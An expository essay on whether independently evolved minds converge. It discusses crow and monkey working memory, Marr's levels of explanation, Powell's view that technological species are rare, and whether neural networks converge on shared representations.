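In *T. rex cognition was T. rex-like*, Jensen, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) criticise both sides. They think neuron counts would be informative if anyone could obtain them, and that warm blood had a major effect on how brains evolved. Caspar and colleagues reply that many warm-blooded fossil groups, like the ceratosaurs, never evolved enlarged brains. But both teams agree that current estimates for dinosaurs are too vague to show how intelligent the animals were.

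### Reconstruction and invention

A fossil skull directly shows the size and shape of the braincase and eye sockets. From these, palaeontologists can estimate the size of the brain and some of its parts, but only as a range. Gardner, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Phylogenetically informed predictions outperform predictive equations in real and simulated data*, tested how best to estimate a missing trait. Predictions were much more accurate when they took account of a species' place on the family tree as well as the general relationship between traits. The range of likely values also widened with the species' evolutionary distance from its known relatives. For *T. rex*, whose nearest living relatives are birds and crocodiles, that range is very wide.

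*Stenonychosaurus* probably had good eyesight and a brain roughly comparable to an ostrich's, but whether it could plan or learn from others is a guess. A guess about *T. rex* making tools is weaker still, because it depends on an uncertain neuron count and an uncertain link between neuron count and toolmaking.

A descendant that never existed has no fossils, but anatomy still sets some limits on what it could have looked like. Any animal with a heavy head must support it, for example, though Russell and Séguin thought of two ways to do that. A fairer version of their experiment would start from several different dinosaurs, let the brain shrink as well as grow, and count how many of the results stood upright. It would still depend on the researchers' judgement about which changes were plausible.

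Russell and Séguin recognised that new fossils could test their model of *Stenonychosaurus* but probably not the dinosauroid. Better skeletons of related dinosaurs have since shown that the model's ribcage was too broad and that its third finger could not work like a thumb, so the dinosauroid's thumb was based on a mistake. Palaeontologists now also think *Stenonychosaurus* had feathers instead of scaly skin.

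## At what levels could independently produced minds match?

Ravens and monkeys can solve some of the same puzzles with brains that are laid out quite differently. Whether this counts as the same outcome evolving twice depends on what we compare. Two animals might solve a problem by different methods, or use the same method to get different things.

### Marr's three levels and a longer list

The British neuroscientist David Marr argued in *Vision* (1982) that a full explanation of any information-processing system has three levels. The *computational* level covers what the system works out and why. The level of *representation and algorithm* covers the form in which it stores information and the steps it follows. The *implementation* level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. One of Marr's examples was a cash register. All cash registers add, but one might store numbers in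 decimal and another in binary, and either could be built from gears or transistors.

Comparing minds calls for a longer list. Desert ants and homing pigeons both find their way home, but an ant can do it by keeping a running total of the distances and directions it has walked, while a pigeon can use landmarks. They solve the same problem by computing different things, so the list below separates problems from computations. It also separates algorithms from representations, because two animals could store information in the same form but use it differently. Finally, it adds motives and feelings, because Marr's "why" concerns what makes a computation right for its task, not what the animal wants.

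| Level | What would have to match | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | The tasks the animals can solve | Give both the same tasks, adapted to their bodies, and compare their success |
| Computation | The answers they reach from the same information | Vary the information and see whether they succeed and fail in the same conditions |
| Algorithm | The steps from information to answer | Make the task gradually harder and compare errors, delays and nerve activity |
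| Representation | The form in which they store information | Find out what they confuse with what, and what their neurons respond to |
| Architecture | The physical parts and their connections | Compare cell types and wiring |
| Motives and feelings | What they want and what they feel | Offer free choices and see what they will work for (feelings have no agreed test) |

A match at one level doesn't guarantee a match at the others. Identical computers can run different programs, so very similar brains might compute different things. A match at any level can be loose or detailed, so Powell and Mariscal's measure of specificity applies at every level.

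### One function, many machines

*Multiple realizability* is the idea that different physical systems can have the same mental state or carry out the same mental process. Hilary Putnam made it famous in the 1960s with the example of pain, which an octopus and a person might both feel despite having very different brains. The idea supports *functionalism*, the theory that something is a pain or a memory because of what it does, whatever it is made of.

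If an ability is multiply realizable, meaning that different mechanisms can produce it, a single comparison can support convergence at one level and contingency at another. When two lineages evolve the same ability with different machinery, the ability looks more robust, because inherited machinery does not explain why it appeared twice. The machinery looks more contingent, because at least two designs work and a lineage's history may decide which one it gets. The second inference is less secure, because an animal's way of life might also predict its design quite well. A flying animal, for instance, may need a lighter brain than a climbing one.

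Barton and Barrett think that comparative psychologists rely on a mistaken evolutionary form of functionalism, often without saying so. They quote the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who wrote that the patterns of activity in which minds exist are "a lot less 'portable' than people often suppose". He may be right about some abilities but not others, so it helps to follow one ability through all the levels.

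### Remembering colours in a crow and a monkey

*Working memory* holds a small amount of information for a short time while an animal uses it. Balakhonov and Rose (2017), in *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity*, tested it in two carrion crows with a task adapted from an experiment on rhesus monkeys. Hahn, Balakhonov and colleagues (2021), in *Working memory capacity of crows and monkeys arises from similar neuronal computations*, then recorded from 362 neurons while two crows did the task. The neurons were in the *nidopallium caudolaterale*, a brain region that has some of the same functions as our prefrontal cortex. A crow saw between two and five coloured squares for 0.8 seconds. After a one-second blank, the squares came back with one colour changed, and the crow had to peck that square.

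| Level | Crow and monkey |
|---|---|
| Problems | Matched on this task |
| Computation | Matched in the limits tested so far |
| Algorithm | Matched in one step, otherwise unknown |
| Representation | Matched in general form, unknown in detail |
| Architecture | Different |
| Motives and feelings | Unknown |

*Problems and computation.* The crows chose correctly 96 per cent of the time when the changed square was the only one on its side of the screen, 78 per cent when there were two on that side and 58 per cent when there were three. Extra squares on the other side made little difference. Monkeys perform very similarly. Both species can hold roughly four items in mind, with largely separate limits for the left and right halves of their view. Failing in the same way is better evidence of a shared computation than succeeding at the same task, because there are many ways to succeed. But the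 separate limits could have partly different causes in the two species, because all the fibres of each optic nerve cross to the opposite side of the brain in birds, whereas only about half do in monkeys.

Crows also have some control over what they remember. Fongaro and Rose (2020), in *Crows control working memory before and after stimulus encoding*, found that crows did better when a cue indicated which item mattered, even if the cue came after the items had disappeared. People benefit from such cues too. Wagener, Rinnert and colleagues (2023), in *Crows protect visual working memory against interference*, found that crows still performed well when they were shown distracting images while remembering another one.

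*Algorithm.* Hahn and colleagues found signs in crows of *divisive normalization*, in which a network scales each neuron's response by the combined activity of many neurons. A neuron's response to two colours together therefore tends to fall midway between its responses to each alone. Suppose a neuron fires 20 times a second when a square at the position it responds to most is red, and 10 times when it is blue. A second square, shown alone somewhere else, makes it fire 10 times. With both squares present, the neuron fires 15 times if the first is red and 10 if it is blue. The difference between red and blue has fallen from 10 to 5, so the neuron carries less information about the colour. The crow neurons that carried colour information behaved much like this, and models based on monkey data predict the same effect.

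This match is detailed but is weak evidence that crows and monkeys independently evolved the same method of remembering. Researchers have also found divisive normalization in fruit flies and in brain areas that process sensory information. It may be inherited from an ancient common ancestor, or it may be useful to almost any nervous system. Hahn and colleagues also could not tell which of several detailed models of working memory fits crows best.

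It is also unclear how either animal keeps the information while the screen is blank. *Working Memory in the Service of Executive Control Functions* describes classic experiments in which some neurons in a monkey's prefrontal cortex fired faster than usual throughout the delay. Many researchers concluded that this firing was the memory. But averaging over many trials can hide gaps in a neuron's activity. *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory* uses simultaneous recordings from many monkey neurons and favours intermittent firing. Most neurons recorded in Hahn's crows carried information only briefly, though together they covered the whole delay. Researchers can't tell whether crows and monkeys use the same mechanism until they agree on how monkeys keep the information.

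Brains can also be compared by the rhythms in their activity. Many models of working memory in mammals depend on these rhythms, but some researchers suspect that they are only a by-product of how the brain is wired. Hahn, Balakhonov and colleagues (2022), in *Oscillations without cortex*, found rhythms in crows that changed with the number of squares and carried information about where the squares were. They came in short bursts, as they do in monkeys. Such rhythms therefore do not require a layered cortex, although the recordings do not show that the rhythms help crows to remember.

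*Representation.* Apostel, Panichello and colleagues (2023), in *Corvids optimize working memory by categorizing continuous stimuli*, studied how two jackdaws, members of the crow family, store colours. The birds saw a colour and later had to find it on a wheel of 64. In nearly 200,000 trials, about half of their answers were within three steps of the right colour, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. When the task demanded more of their memory, their answers drifted towards certain preferred colours, much as someone who saw navy blue might remember only "blue". Humans and monkeys make the same kind of error. Drifting towards a few stable colours makes a memory less exact but protects it from random noise.

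The categories may still differ. Jackdaws have four types of colour receptor and macaques have three, so they probably do not experience the same range of colours. In primates, the preferred colours also depend partly on which colours are common in the surroundings, so similar surroundings could produce similar categories. Comparing neurons is even harder, because small changes to a task can change what they encode. One monkey experiment also involved remembering coloured squares but asked a slightly different question. In that experiment, prefrontal neurons encoded location and carried almost no information about colour.

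*Architecture.* The crow's *nidopallium caudolaterale* lacks the layers found in the monkey's prefrontal cortex. According to *NSF Workshop Report*, parts of the bird brain that process sensory information have layers and columns, so the difference is greatest in the regions that matter most for working memory. The *nidopallium caudolaterale* and the prefrontal cortex still have similar connections. Both receive information from all the senses, send signals towards areas that control movement and have a rich supply of dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from rewards.

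Like working memory, selective attention and time estimation match across this difference. *Neuronal correlates of endogenous selective attention in the endbrain of crows* reports that neurons in the same region reflect which position a crow has chosen to attend to. Johnston, Kirschhock and Nieder (2025), in *A neuronal correlate for time interval estimation in the crow’s telencephalon*, trained crows to wait at least 1.5, 3 or 6 seconds before responding. Many neurons there were tuned to particular durations, and their combined activity predicted how long a bird intended to wait.

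*Motives and feelings.* The crows were on a controlled diet and worked for food pellets, so their willingness to peck shows that hungry crows want food. It shows very little about what crows and monkeys would use their memories for if left alone, because the researchers supplied the goal. We know even less about whether remembering a colour feels like anything to either animal.

### Would good reasoners want the same things?

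In *Logic, passion and the problem of convergence*, the biologist Daniel McShea (2017) considers whether minds that reason alike would also have similar motives. He starts from the 18th-century philosopher David Hume's view that reason alone never moves anyone to act. A person can work out that a path leads to water, but only thirst makes that a reason to take it. On this view, it is confused to say that reason can overcome emotion, because only something we want or care about can do that.

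McShea therefore replaces the usual division between reason and emotion with one between *non-affective* capacities, such as logic, calculation and problem solving, and *affective* capacities, which include wants, preferences and cares as well as emotions. He argues that, given certain assumptions, thinking species would probably converge on the non-affective capacities but would be much less likely to converge on the affective ones.

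Independently evolved minds could plausibly match in how well they reason but differ in what they want, because the rules of good reasoning do not depend on an animal's goals. A species that cannot learn where food tends to be will go hungry whether it eats fruit or carrion. But two species could be equally good at planning even if one plans to protect its young and the other lays thousands of eggs and leaves them.

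Two alien species could be equally good at mathematics but have different attitudes to outsiders. In Cato Unbound's *Extraterrestrial Evolutionary Psychology* (2014), the anthropologist Jerome Barkow argues that if a species became intelligent through competition between groups of its own kind, as our ancestors may have done, its members would probably favour their own group. He suggests we should emphasise our friendliness when we contact such a species. If a species became intelligent while fighting a rival intelligent species, it might have evolved an automatic hatred of all other intelligent species.

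The economist Robin Hanson objected that a civilization millions of years old would have had time to adapt to its later surroundings, so its original environment would matter much less. Barkow answered in Cato Unbound's *Evolution Won't Go Away* (2014) that evolution can be very slow as well as fast, and that a trait may face no pressure to change if it works very well. Even if Hanson is right, old civilizations would come to want the same things only if their later surroundings were alike.

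McShea's distinction has limits. Natural selection should give almost any animal some of the wants we have, such as to avoid injury and find food. The case for divergence is therefore strongest for more particular wants, such as the desire for company or revenge. Some philosophers, following Immanuel Kant, reject Hume's starting point and think reason can provide motives of its own. If they are right, species that reason well might come to agree about some of their goals.

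Barton and Barrett would question separating emotion from thinking, since they regard emotion, like movement and the senses, as part of how an animal thinks. What an animal wants affects what it notices and practises, so different motives could lead to different skills. The crow experiments do not test this, because the researchers gave the birds the same task as the monkeys and a reason to do it.

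### How many ways are there to build a mind?

In a 2017 paper, "Evolutionary convergence and biologically embodied cognition", the philosopher Fred Keijzer argued that we cannot judge how far cognition has converged until we have a clear idea of what counts as cognition and have mapped the forms it could take. Researchers usually start from human abilities such as planning and look for them in other animals. Keijzer would start from how living things, including very simple organisms, sense and act. In a later paper, "Demarcating cognition", he proposed separating the concept of cognition from our intuitions about which things have minds, and revising the concept as biologists learn more.

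What we can infer from a match depends on how many options there were. Suppose two lineages each settle at random on one of several equally good ways to store a memory. If there are two ways, the lineages will match half the time by luck. With 100, they will match only 1 per cent of the time, so a match would need explanation, such as shared inheritance or one way being better than the rest. If only one way is possible, they are certain to match, which would be good evidence that other histories would contain it too. Nobody knows how many workable ways there are to hold four colours in mind, so it is hard to say how surprising the similarity between crows and monkeys is.

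Keijzer's map would cover designs, including any that no lineage has evolved, whereas the denominator missing from catalogues of convergence is a count of lineages. Living animals can reveal only some of these designs. *Evolution of Brains and Computers* suggests studying artificial minds as well, and quotes the writer Kevin Kelly's guess that the possible minds include many with traits "far outside what we have evolved".

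We may never have a complete map, but we do not need one to conclude that crows and monkeys have similar memory limits. Keijzer's point matters most for claims about what evolution *must* produce. Conway Morris's suggestion that only one kind of mind might be able to evolve, for example, was a claim about the whole map based on a few places on it.

### Where Gould and Conway Morris still disagree

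Some of the dispute disappears if we separate the levels at which minds could match. Conway Morris could be right that many histories of life would produce animals that remember, plan and use tools, and Gould could be right that their brains, bodies and desires would be unlike any on Earth. Dornhaus similarly expects that complex alien life may well include good problem solvers that learn, use tools and predict one another's behaviour, but not minds like ours.

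Both men could also be right if outcomes repeat within a phylum but not across phyla, a pattern that Powell and Mariscal think Gould's view predicts. Crows and monkeys are both vertebrates, so even a perfect match between their memories would fit this pattern. Octopuses would be a better test because they belong to a different phylum. If their memory had the same limits and kinds of error, Conway Morris would have a much stronger case that the computation is robust. If they remembered just as well in a quite different way, he could still claim convergence at the level of problems, but Gould's followers could argue that the levels below it are contingent.

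Conway Morris expected evolution to produce minds like ours in most respects, perhaps even with the same music and language, which would require matches at nearly every level. Gould thought this extremely unlikely. If McShea is right about wants and emotions, Gould has the stronger case, even if reasoning converges.

They also disagreed about how often a replay would produce advanced problem solvers of any kind. They disputed whether the asteroid made such minds possible or only made them appear sooner. Distinguishing the levels doesn't settle this dispute, because it is about whether such minds would appear at all.

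## Could minds be common and technological minds rare?

Gould could be right about bodies and Conway Morris about problem solving, and technological species could still be rare. The philosopher Rachell Powell, who devised the tests of specificity, independence and scope with Mariscal, defends roughly this position in her 2020 book *Contingency and Convergence*. In her summary of the project on the Templeton Foundation's website, she concludes that if complex multicellular life is common in the universe, thinking and feeling species probably are too. She also concludes that technological species are probably rare, because the abilities behind *cumulative culture*, in which each generation improves on what the last one learned, depend on a peculiar set of accidents.

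"Rare" here means rare compared with minds in general, so technological minds could still be numerous. If animals with minds evolve on 100 million planets in our galaxy, and one in 100,000 of those planets produces a technological species, there would be 1,000 technological species, though perhaps not at the same time.

### From eyes to minds

Powell accepts much of what Gould said about bodies and gives a developmental reason for it. An embryo grows through a long series of steps, each depending on earlier ones. Once evolution has added many later steps, a change to an early one disrupts everything that follows. Cambrian body plans therefore became very hard to alter, and slightly different events at the start could have fixed different ones. She told Carroll in January 2026 that people commit a "bundling fallacy" when they imagine aliens, treating a particular body and intelligence as if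 they came together. The film *Arrival*, for example, gives its aliens both a squid-like body and great intelligence.

Powell's case for minds begins with senses that form images, which show an animal where objects are and what shape they have. In *Theoretical Implications of Convergent Evolution*, she lists vision, echolocation and electrolocation, which detects objects by the way they distort an electric field. Physical laws limit the ways to form an image from light, sound or electricity, so she expects unrelated lineages to evolve them repeatedly. The evidence is strong for eyes but weaker for the other two senses, because their well-studied examples are all vertebrates, which already had brains. Those examples do suggest that animals could form images without light, such as in an ocean under ice.

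An image is useful only to an animal that can act on it. Jellyfish have camera eyes but no central brain, so eyes alone are not enough to produce one. Powell links brains to the combination of sharp vision and an active body, which arthropods, vertebrates and cephalopods each evolved. Coombs and Trestman's survey found the same combination in the same three groups, although they had chosen those groups in advance. Barton and Barrett note that the supposedly non-visual parts of the primate cortex tend to be larger where the brain receives more visual input. Some visual areas also take part in attention, working memory and processing numbers. Barton and Barrett argue from these findings that thinking cannot be separated from sensing, but the findings also give some support to Powell's view that brains that evolved for vision came to be used for thinking.

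A hunting animal must work out which colours, shapes and movements belong to the same object, follow that object through space, and classify it as food, danger or an obstacle. Powell thinks that bees do all this and so perceive a single scene full of objects, much as we do. Bees can also learn a rule such as "choose the one that matches" with shapes and then apply it to smells. Powell is more cautious about consciousness. If it comes with perceiving such a scene, it has also evolved several times, but scientists cannot yet tell whether it does.

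Powell argues that these repeated origins avoid the observation selection effect. We were bound to find one lineage with a mind on our planet, but we could have existed without the other two. Suppose that planets with animals have *m* independent origins of minds on average, and that the number per planet follows a Poisson distribution. If *m* is 0.001, only about one in six million of the planets with any minds have three or more origins. If *m* is 3, about 61 per cent do. Three independent origins are therefore strong evidence that minds evolve readily once there are animals.

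The origins may not be independent, however. Powell told Carroll that arthropod predators were hunting in Cambrian seas, probably before vertebrates had heads, and that they set off arms races. If those predators drove the ancestors of vertebrates and cephalopods to evolve better eyes and brains, all three origins could depend on one chance event. The test of independence that Powell and Mariscal proposed would miss this link because it checks for shared developmental machinery, and these lineages would have been linked only by predation.

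### Why technology might be different

Powell's main evidence that cumulative culture is contingent is how late it appeared. By her account, humans had language, imitation and close cooperation, possibly for hundreds of thousands of years, before their technology began to improve quickly. For about 99 per cent of our history, we affected our surroundings no more than other social carnivores did. She thinks one could list 30 or 40 separate adaptations that mattered, many of which evolved for unrelated reasons. Walking upright, for instance, freed the hands millions of years before our ancestors made much use of them for fine work.

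The odds of one lineage acquiring all the traits needed for technology depend on how many are necessary, which nobody knows, and on whether some make others more useful, as teaching and language probably do. The same is true of the human features on Conway Morris's list.

The long delay could also have other explanations. Dornhaus reports that anthropologists infer from the archaeological record, with considerable uncertainty, that language appeared only about 50,000 years ago. If so, our ancestors may have lacked one important ability, rather than needing a long run of accidents. People in the Middle East, China, New Guinea and the Americas also took up farming separately within several thousand years of one another, which would be strange if each case needed rare luck. A change in climate or the slow build-up of knowledge is a more likely explanation. But all these farmers belonged to one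 species, so their success is weak evidence about whether dolphins or crows could develop technology.

Powell adds that about 70,000 years ago the breeding population of our species may have fallen to around 2,000, and that we could easily have died out. Technology might still have arisen on Earth if we had, because Neanderthals were still alive.

### Is the argument only a "how possibly" story?

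A critical review calls Powell's book, at best, a weak "how possibly" argument, the philosophers' term for an explanation that shows how something could have happened without showing that it did or was likely to. The reviewer complains that Powell ignores contrary evidence, and that the book still uses humans as the standard for everything else by treating us as both continuous with other animals and unique.

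The first complaint is too harsh about eyes and brains. The repeated origins of eyes are evidence about what tends to happen, even if the number of independent cases is uncertain. The complaint is fairer about consciousness, where the argument depends on an assumption nobody can test. It is also fair about culture. Even Powell compares listing the adaptations behind culture to a parlour game, and a list of traits that helped one species does not show how often other species would acquire them.

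Barton and Barrett illustrate human bias by observing that researchers ask whether crows are "feathered apes" but never whether apes are wingless crows. Powell seems less prone to this bias than most. She doubts that humans are smarter than dolphins, and argues that ants enforce social rules more thoroughly than chimpanzees do. She does ask about technology, a human speciality, but asking how often a trait evolves does not rank it above other traits.

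### Does simple life usually become complex?

Powell's argument starts from complex multicellular life. Bains and Schulze-Makuch (2016), in *The Cosmic Zoo*, argue that such life is nearly inevitable wherever life exists. They sort the major innovations in life's history into three models.

| Model | What delays the innovation | What happens in other lineages |
|---|---|---|
| Critical path | Necessary conditions take time to develop | It recurs whenever the conditions are right, usually by similar mechanisms |
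| Random walk | It needs one or more very improbable events | It almost never recurs |
| Many paths | It needs some luck, but many different combinations of events would do | It recurs by different mechanisms |

Their name for an innovation that prevents its own repetition, as Mills and colleagues think several may have done, is "pulling up the ladder".

Bains and Schulze-Makuch class the capture of light energy as a "many paths" innovation. Besides the chlorophyll and retinal systems, they suggest that some fungi and an aphid may have evolved two more ways to capture light, although neither the fungi nor the aphid is known to live on it. They also argue that the partnership behind complex cells was not a freak event, since one organism often comes to live inside another. Between 10 and 15 per cent of insects carry bacteria that supply them with nutrients, and some bacteria live inside other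 bacteria. But nobody knows whether the cell that took in the ancestor of mitochondria already had a nucleus, so the difficult step may have been something other than the partnership.

They ask whether a function has evolved repeatedly, regardless of how it evolved. They compare this to estimating a coin's chance of landing heads from many tosses. Because image-forming vision has evolved at least ten times, they conclude that vision is likely to evolve. But they don't count the times it could have evolved and didn't, so their estimate lacks a denominator. The catalogues of convergence have the same problem.

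Innovations that happened only once are the bigger difficulty. Photosynthesis that releases oxygen might have been easy to evolve, with the first organisms that had it preventing others from evolving it again, or it might have been extremely unlikely. Bains and Schulze-Makuch prefer the first explanation but call their own argument for it weak, and they accept that this step might be an obstacle to complex life. "Nearly inevitable" is therefore too strong. If they are right, minds could be almost as common as life, and the main obstacles to technology would lie before life began or after minds evolved.

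### Does intelligence limit itself?

Powell thinks few lineages ever acquire everything a technological species needs. Arold (2021), in *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, suspects that many could, but that natural selection usually prevents it.

Arold begins by arguing that the ingredients are not especially hard to evolve. The human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain. It grows so large because its rapid foetal growth continues into infancy. When researchers made the gene *Pax6* behave in embryonic mice more as it does in humans, the mice produced more of the cells that give rise to neurons. This suggests that larger brains can evolve through fairly ordinary genetic changes. Arold adds that various foods and foraging methods could supply the extra energy a larger brain needs, and that more than a hundred bird species use tools.

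Selection favours greater intelligence only while a further increase brings an animal more than it costs. Arold proposes that intelligence itself drives up the cost in three ways:

- *Conflict.* Capuchin monkeys are clever and have complicated societies, but the main cause of death for a capuchin is a fight with another capuchin. They also play harmful games, such as poking one another in the eyeballs.
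- *Mental illness.* Some genes that help to build complex brains also raise the risk of disorders. Longer repeats in the gene behind Huntington's disease, for example, seem to help the early nervous system form but make the disease more likely.
- *Exhausted resources.* Long-tailed macaques on islands in Thailand open shellfish with stones, so efficiently that they have severely depleted the shellfish. If this continues, the tools may stop being worth using.

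The macaques are the best of these examples because they show how a technology could remove its own benefit. The capuchins are less convincing because selection depends on how each monkey fares against its rivals, so a violent society could favour intelligence if clever monkeys win more fights. Huntington's disease usually appears in middle age, after many people have had children, so selection against it is fairly weak.

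Arold suggests that our ancestors' brains grew quickly, as a by-product of other changes, while they lived at only about 10 people per 100 square kilometres, so they had large brains before crowding made the disadvantages severe. But cumulative culture probably benefits from having many people to learn from, so sparse populations would have made it harder to develop.

Many clever lineages have stayed at about the same level of intelligence for millions of years. Arold's theory predicts this, but it would also happen if more intelligence brought them no benefit. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could check whether the cleverest animals in wild populations leave fewer offspring and, if so, whether the reason is conflict, illness or lack of food.

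### An ornament like a peacock's tail

Dornhaus expects cognitive ability to be widespread on other planets with life, but makes an exception for human intelligence, which she attributes to mate choice. She reaches this explanation largely by ruling out others. She argues that neither life on the African savannah nor a special suitability of primates explains why only humans evolved it, since many other large mammals lived on the savannah and there are many other primates. Large social groups might have favoured it, but group size and social complexity predict intelligence poorly in carnivores, birds and insects. Early human populations also did not grow as brains got bigger, though one might expect them to if bigger brains had greatly improved survival. Mate choice, by contrast, can quickly exaggerate a trait with little practical use, and which trait it exaggerates is more or less arbitrary.

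This explanation would account for the speed of human brain growth, but ruling out other causes one at a time does not rule out a combination of them. A savannah habitat, primate hands and a complex society might together have caused rapid brain growth, even if none of them could have caused it alone.

Even if Dornhaus is right, technological intelligence need not be very rare. Mate choice is common, and long ornamental tails have evolved in widowbirds and birds of paradise as well as peacocks. To take invented numbers, if 10,000 brainy species on a planet each exaggerated one of 1,000 possible traits at random, about ten would exaggerate intelligence. An arbitrary trait can therefore be unusual among species and still turn up on most planets with enough such species.

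### What would count against the intermediate position?

Evidence that the last common ancestor of arthropods, vertebrates and cephalopods already had a complex brain would seriously weaken the claim that minds are common, because it would reduce three origins to one. Fossils showing that brains and eyes improved in vertebrates and cephalopods only in response to arthropod predators would also seriously weaken it. Telescopes will not help much to show whether minds are common, since they might detect oxygen on a planet but not animals such as octopuses.

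Signals from several unrelated civilizations would show that technological minds are not so rare. Continued silence would settle little, as Mayr himself accepted.

Cumulative culture in a distant relative would also count against Powell, and New Caledonian crows are a disputed candidate. They cut tools from the edges of pandanus leaves, in designs that vary from place to place. In 2003 Gavin Hunt and Russell Gray proposed that the crows had developed the more complex designs from simpler ones over generations. In 2014 Hunt raised the alternative that crows had invented each design separately. The case for cumulative culture would be much stronger if researchers saw a design improve in several stages and found that young crows could make the latest version only after contact with birds that already used it.

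## Would any capable optimizer arrive at a similar cognitive design?

Crows, apes and octopuses all inherited nerve cells from a common ancestor, and natural selection shaped all their brains. Artificial neural networks have no such ancestor and come from a different kind of search. An *optimizer* is any process that searches for designs that score well on some measure. Natural selection is an optimizer that keeps random variations that leave more descendants. Developers usually produce neural networks with *gradient descent*, which repeatedly calculates how to adjust the strengths of a network's connections to reduce its errors.

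If only a few designs for a mind work well, as Conway Morris thought, evolution and AI development should both find them. If the design depends mainly on where a search starts and which steps come first, as Gould's view implies, the two should produce minds that solve the same problems in different ways. Ricard Solé and Luís Seoane set out both possibilities for AI in *Evolution of Brains and Computers*. A similarity between a network and a brain supports convergence only if the network's designers did not copy it from the brain and the training data did not supply it. For a difference to support contingency, the network and the brain must do the job about equally well.

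### Minsky's argument that simple ideas are scarce

Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher at MIT, argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) that people could talk to intelligent aliens because both would think in similar ways. He gave two reasons, though he called his own arguments "very weak".

Minsky's first premise was that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials. An animal can't store everything it has ever seen, so it needs a compact way to represent what matters. He inferred that every intelligence must develop symbols for objects, causes and goals, and must remember the procedures that achieve those goals.

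His second reason was that simple, useful ideas are scarce. In a passage that Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes, he predicted that every evolving intelligence would eventually find "certain very special ideas", such as arithmetic and causal reasoning, because they are so much simpler than the alternatives. Suppose a search tries simple procedures before complicated ones, and only one of the million simplest can count. Any such search for a way to count will find that procedure first, whether on Earth or elsewhere.

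The weak point in Minsky's argument is that simplicity depends on what a system is made of. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes a pocket calculator very few steps, but most people need pencil and paper. Minds built from different parts might therefore come across different ideas first. The argument is most convincing for something like counting, which is simple on almost any machinery. It doesn't extend to motives, because Minsky assumed that the aliens would want to cooperate.

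### What does evolution's success show about building AI?

Philosophers and technologists including David Chalmers and Hans Moravec have argued that if evolution could produce human intelligence without foresight, engineers should be able to produce it too. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that this assumes evolution did not need extraordinary luck. Perhaps a smooth path of small improvements leads from simple nervous systems to human intelligence, and evolution follows it on most planets with life, or perhaps human intelligence evolves on only one such planet in 10^1000. Our existence can't show which is true, because we would find ourselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved in either case, which is known as an observation selection effect.

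Other clever animals are better evidence, since we could have existed without them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that Shulman and Bostrom use octopuses, crows and elephants in this way. In a set of slides, Shulman gives three possible explanations for these animals:

- Human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily once there are simple nervous systems.
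- Intelligence like a crow's or an octopus's evolves easily, but the step from there to human intelligence is hard.
- The common ancestor of these animals happened to have a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend, and we could exist only on a planet where that had happened.

The third explanation is the biggest problem for arguments from convergence. Octopuses and crows might have evolved their abilities separately but still benefited from the same early stroke of luck. Complex cognition would then look like a reliable outcome of evolution on Earth but be rare elsewhere.

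Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, on some assumptions about selection effects, intelligence could still be exceptionally hard to evolve. But the evidence rules out many particular ways it might be hard, so they think evolution's success should make us somewhat more confident that engineers can build human-level AI.

Shulman and Bostrom also estimated how much computing power it would take to replay the evolution of nervous systems. They assumed that about 10^25 neurons are alive at any time and that the computer would have to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year. This would take between 10^31 and 10^44 calculations per second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons were, although their inputs seem to give a lower limit nearer 10^34. The fastest supercomputer at the time could do 10^16. Engineers could greatly reduce the computation needed by selecting directly for intelligence,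 which natural selection does not do, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce it by a factor of 10^5 or 10^25.

Developers have since taken a much shorter route by training networks on text that people had written. The success of AI is weak evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because the training began with the products of evolved minds.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

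*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for convergence among neural networks. A network turns each image or sentence into a long list of numbers, called its *representation*, and usually gives similar things similar lists. The paper proposes that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato, who compared what we perceive to shadows cast by a truer world.

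The numbers in two networks' lists are not directly comparable, so Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead. They took a set of images with captions, gave the images to a vision network and the captions to a language network, and found the *k* items that each network placed closest to a given item. If *A* and *B* are those two sets of neighbours, the score for that item is

(number of items in both *A* and *B*) / *k*.

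If two of an item's ten neighbours are the same in each network, the item's score is 0.2. The average score over all items measures how well the networks agree.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks were more alike. They also found that better language models agreed more closely with vision models. The highest agreement score was about 0.16, well above the 0.01 expected by chance for ten neighbours among 1,024 items but far below the maximum of 1. The researchers left open whether this counts as strong or weak agreement.

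They suggest three reasons why networks might converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, much as lineages in Jiang and colleagues' simulation ended up closer together when selection acted on more traits. Larger networks are more likely to be able to represent the best solution. Networks also tend to favour simple solutions, which should keep large networks from settling on needlessly complicated ones.

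Huh and colleagues also show mathematically how networks that see different kinds of data could converge. Some networks learn which things tend to occur together. In an idealised case, the similarity that such a network gives to *a* and *b* approaches, up to a constant,

log [ P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*)) ].

If lemons and the colour yellow each appear in 10 per cent of scenes, they would appear together in 1 per cent by chance. If they actually appear together in 5 per cent, that is five times the chance rate, and the natural logarithm of 5 is about 1.6. Suppose that every event produces exactly one image and one caption. The same things will then occur together equally often in the images and in the captions, so networks trained on either will learn the same similarities.

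Real images and captions do not correspond one to one. "A dog in a park" could describe millions of photographs, and no photograph can express "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example that Huh and colleagues themselves give.

Colour is a better example. Some networks learned which colours appear together in photographs, and others learned which colour words appear together in text. Both arranged colours in roughly the way people perceive them. But ordinary digital photographs record three colour channels chosen to suit human eyes, and human speakers chose the words. Jackdaws have an extra type of colour receptor, so a civilization descended from them might build cameras that recorded a different range of colours.

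### Testing the hypothesis

Two 2025 studies cited by Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between networks depends on the kind of data. In one, agreement varied with how much information the two kinds of data shared. In the other, networks trained only on three-dimensional shapes agreed less with the other networks.

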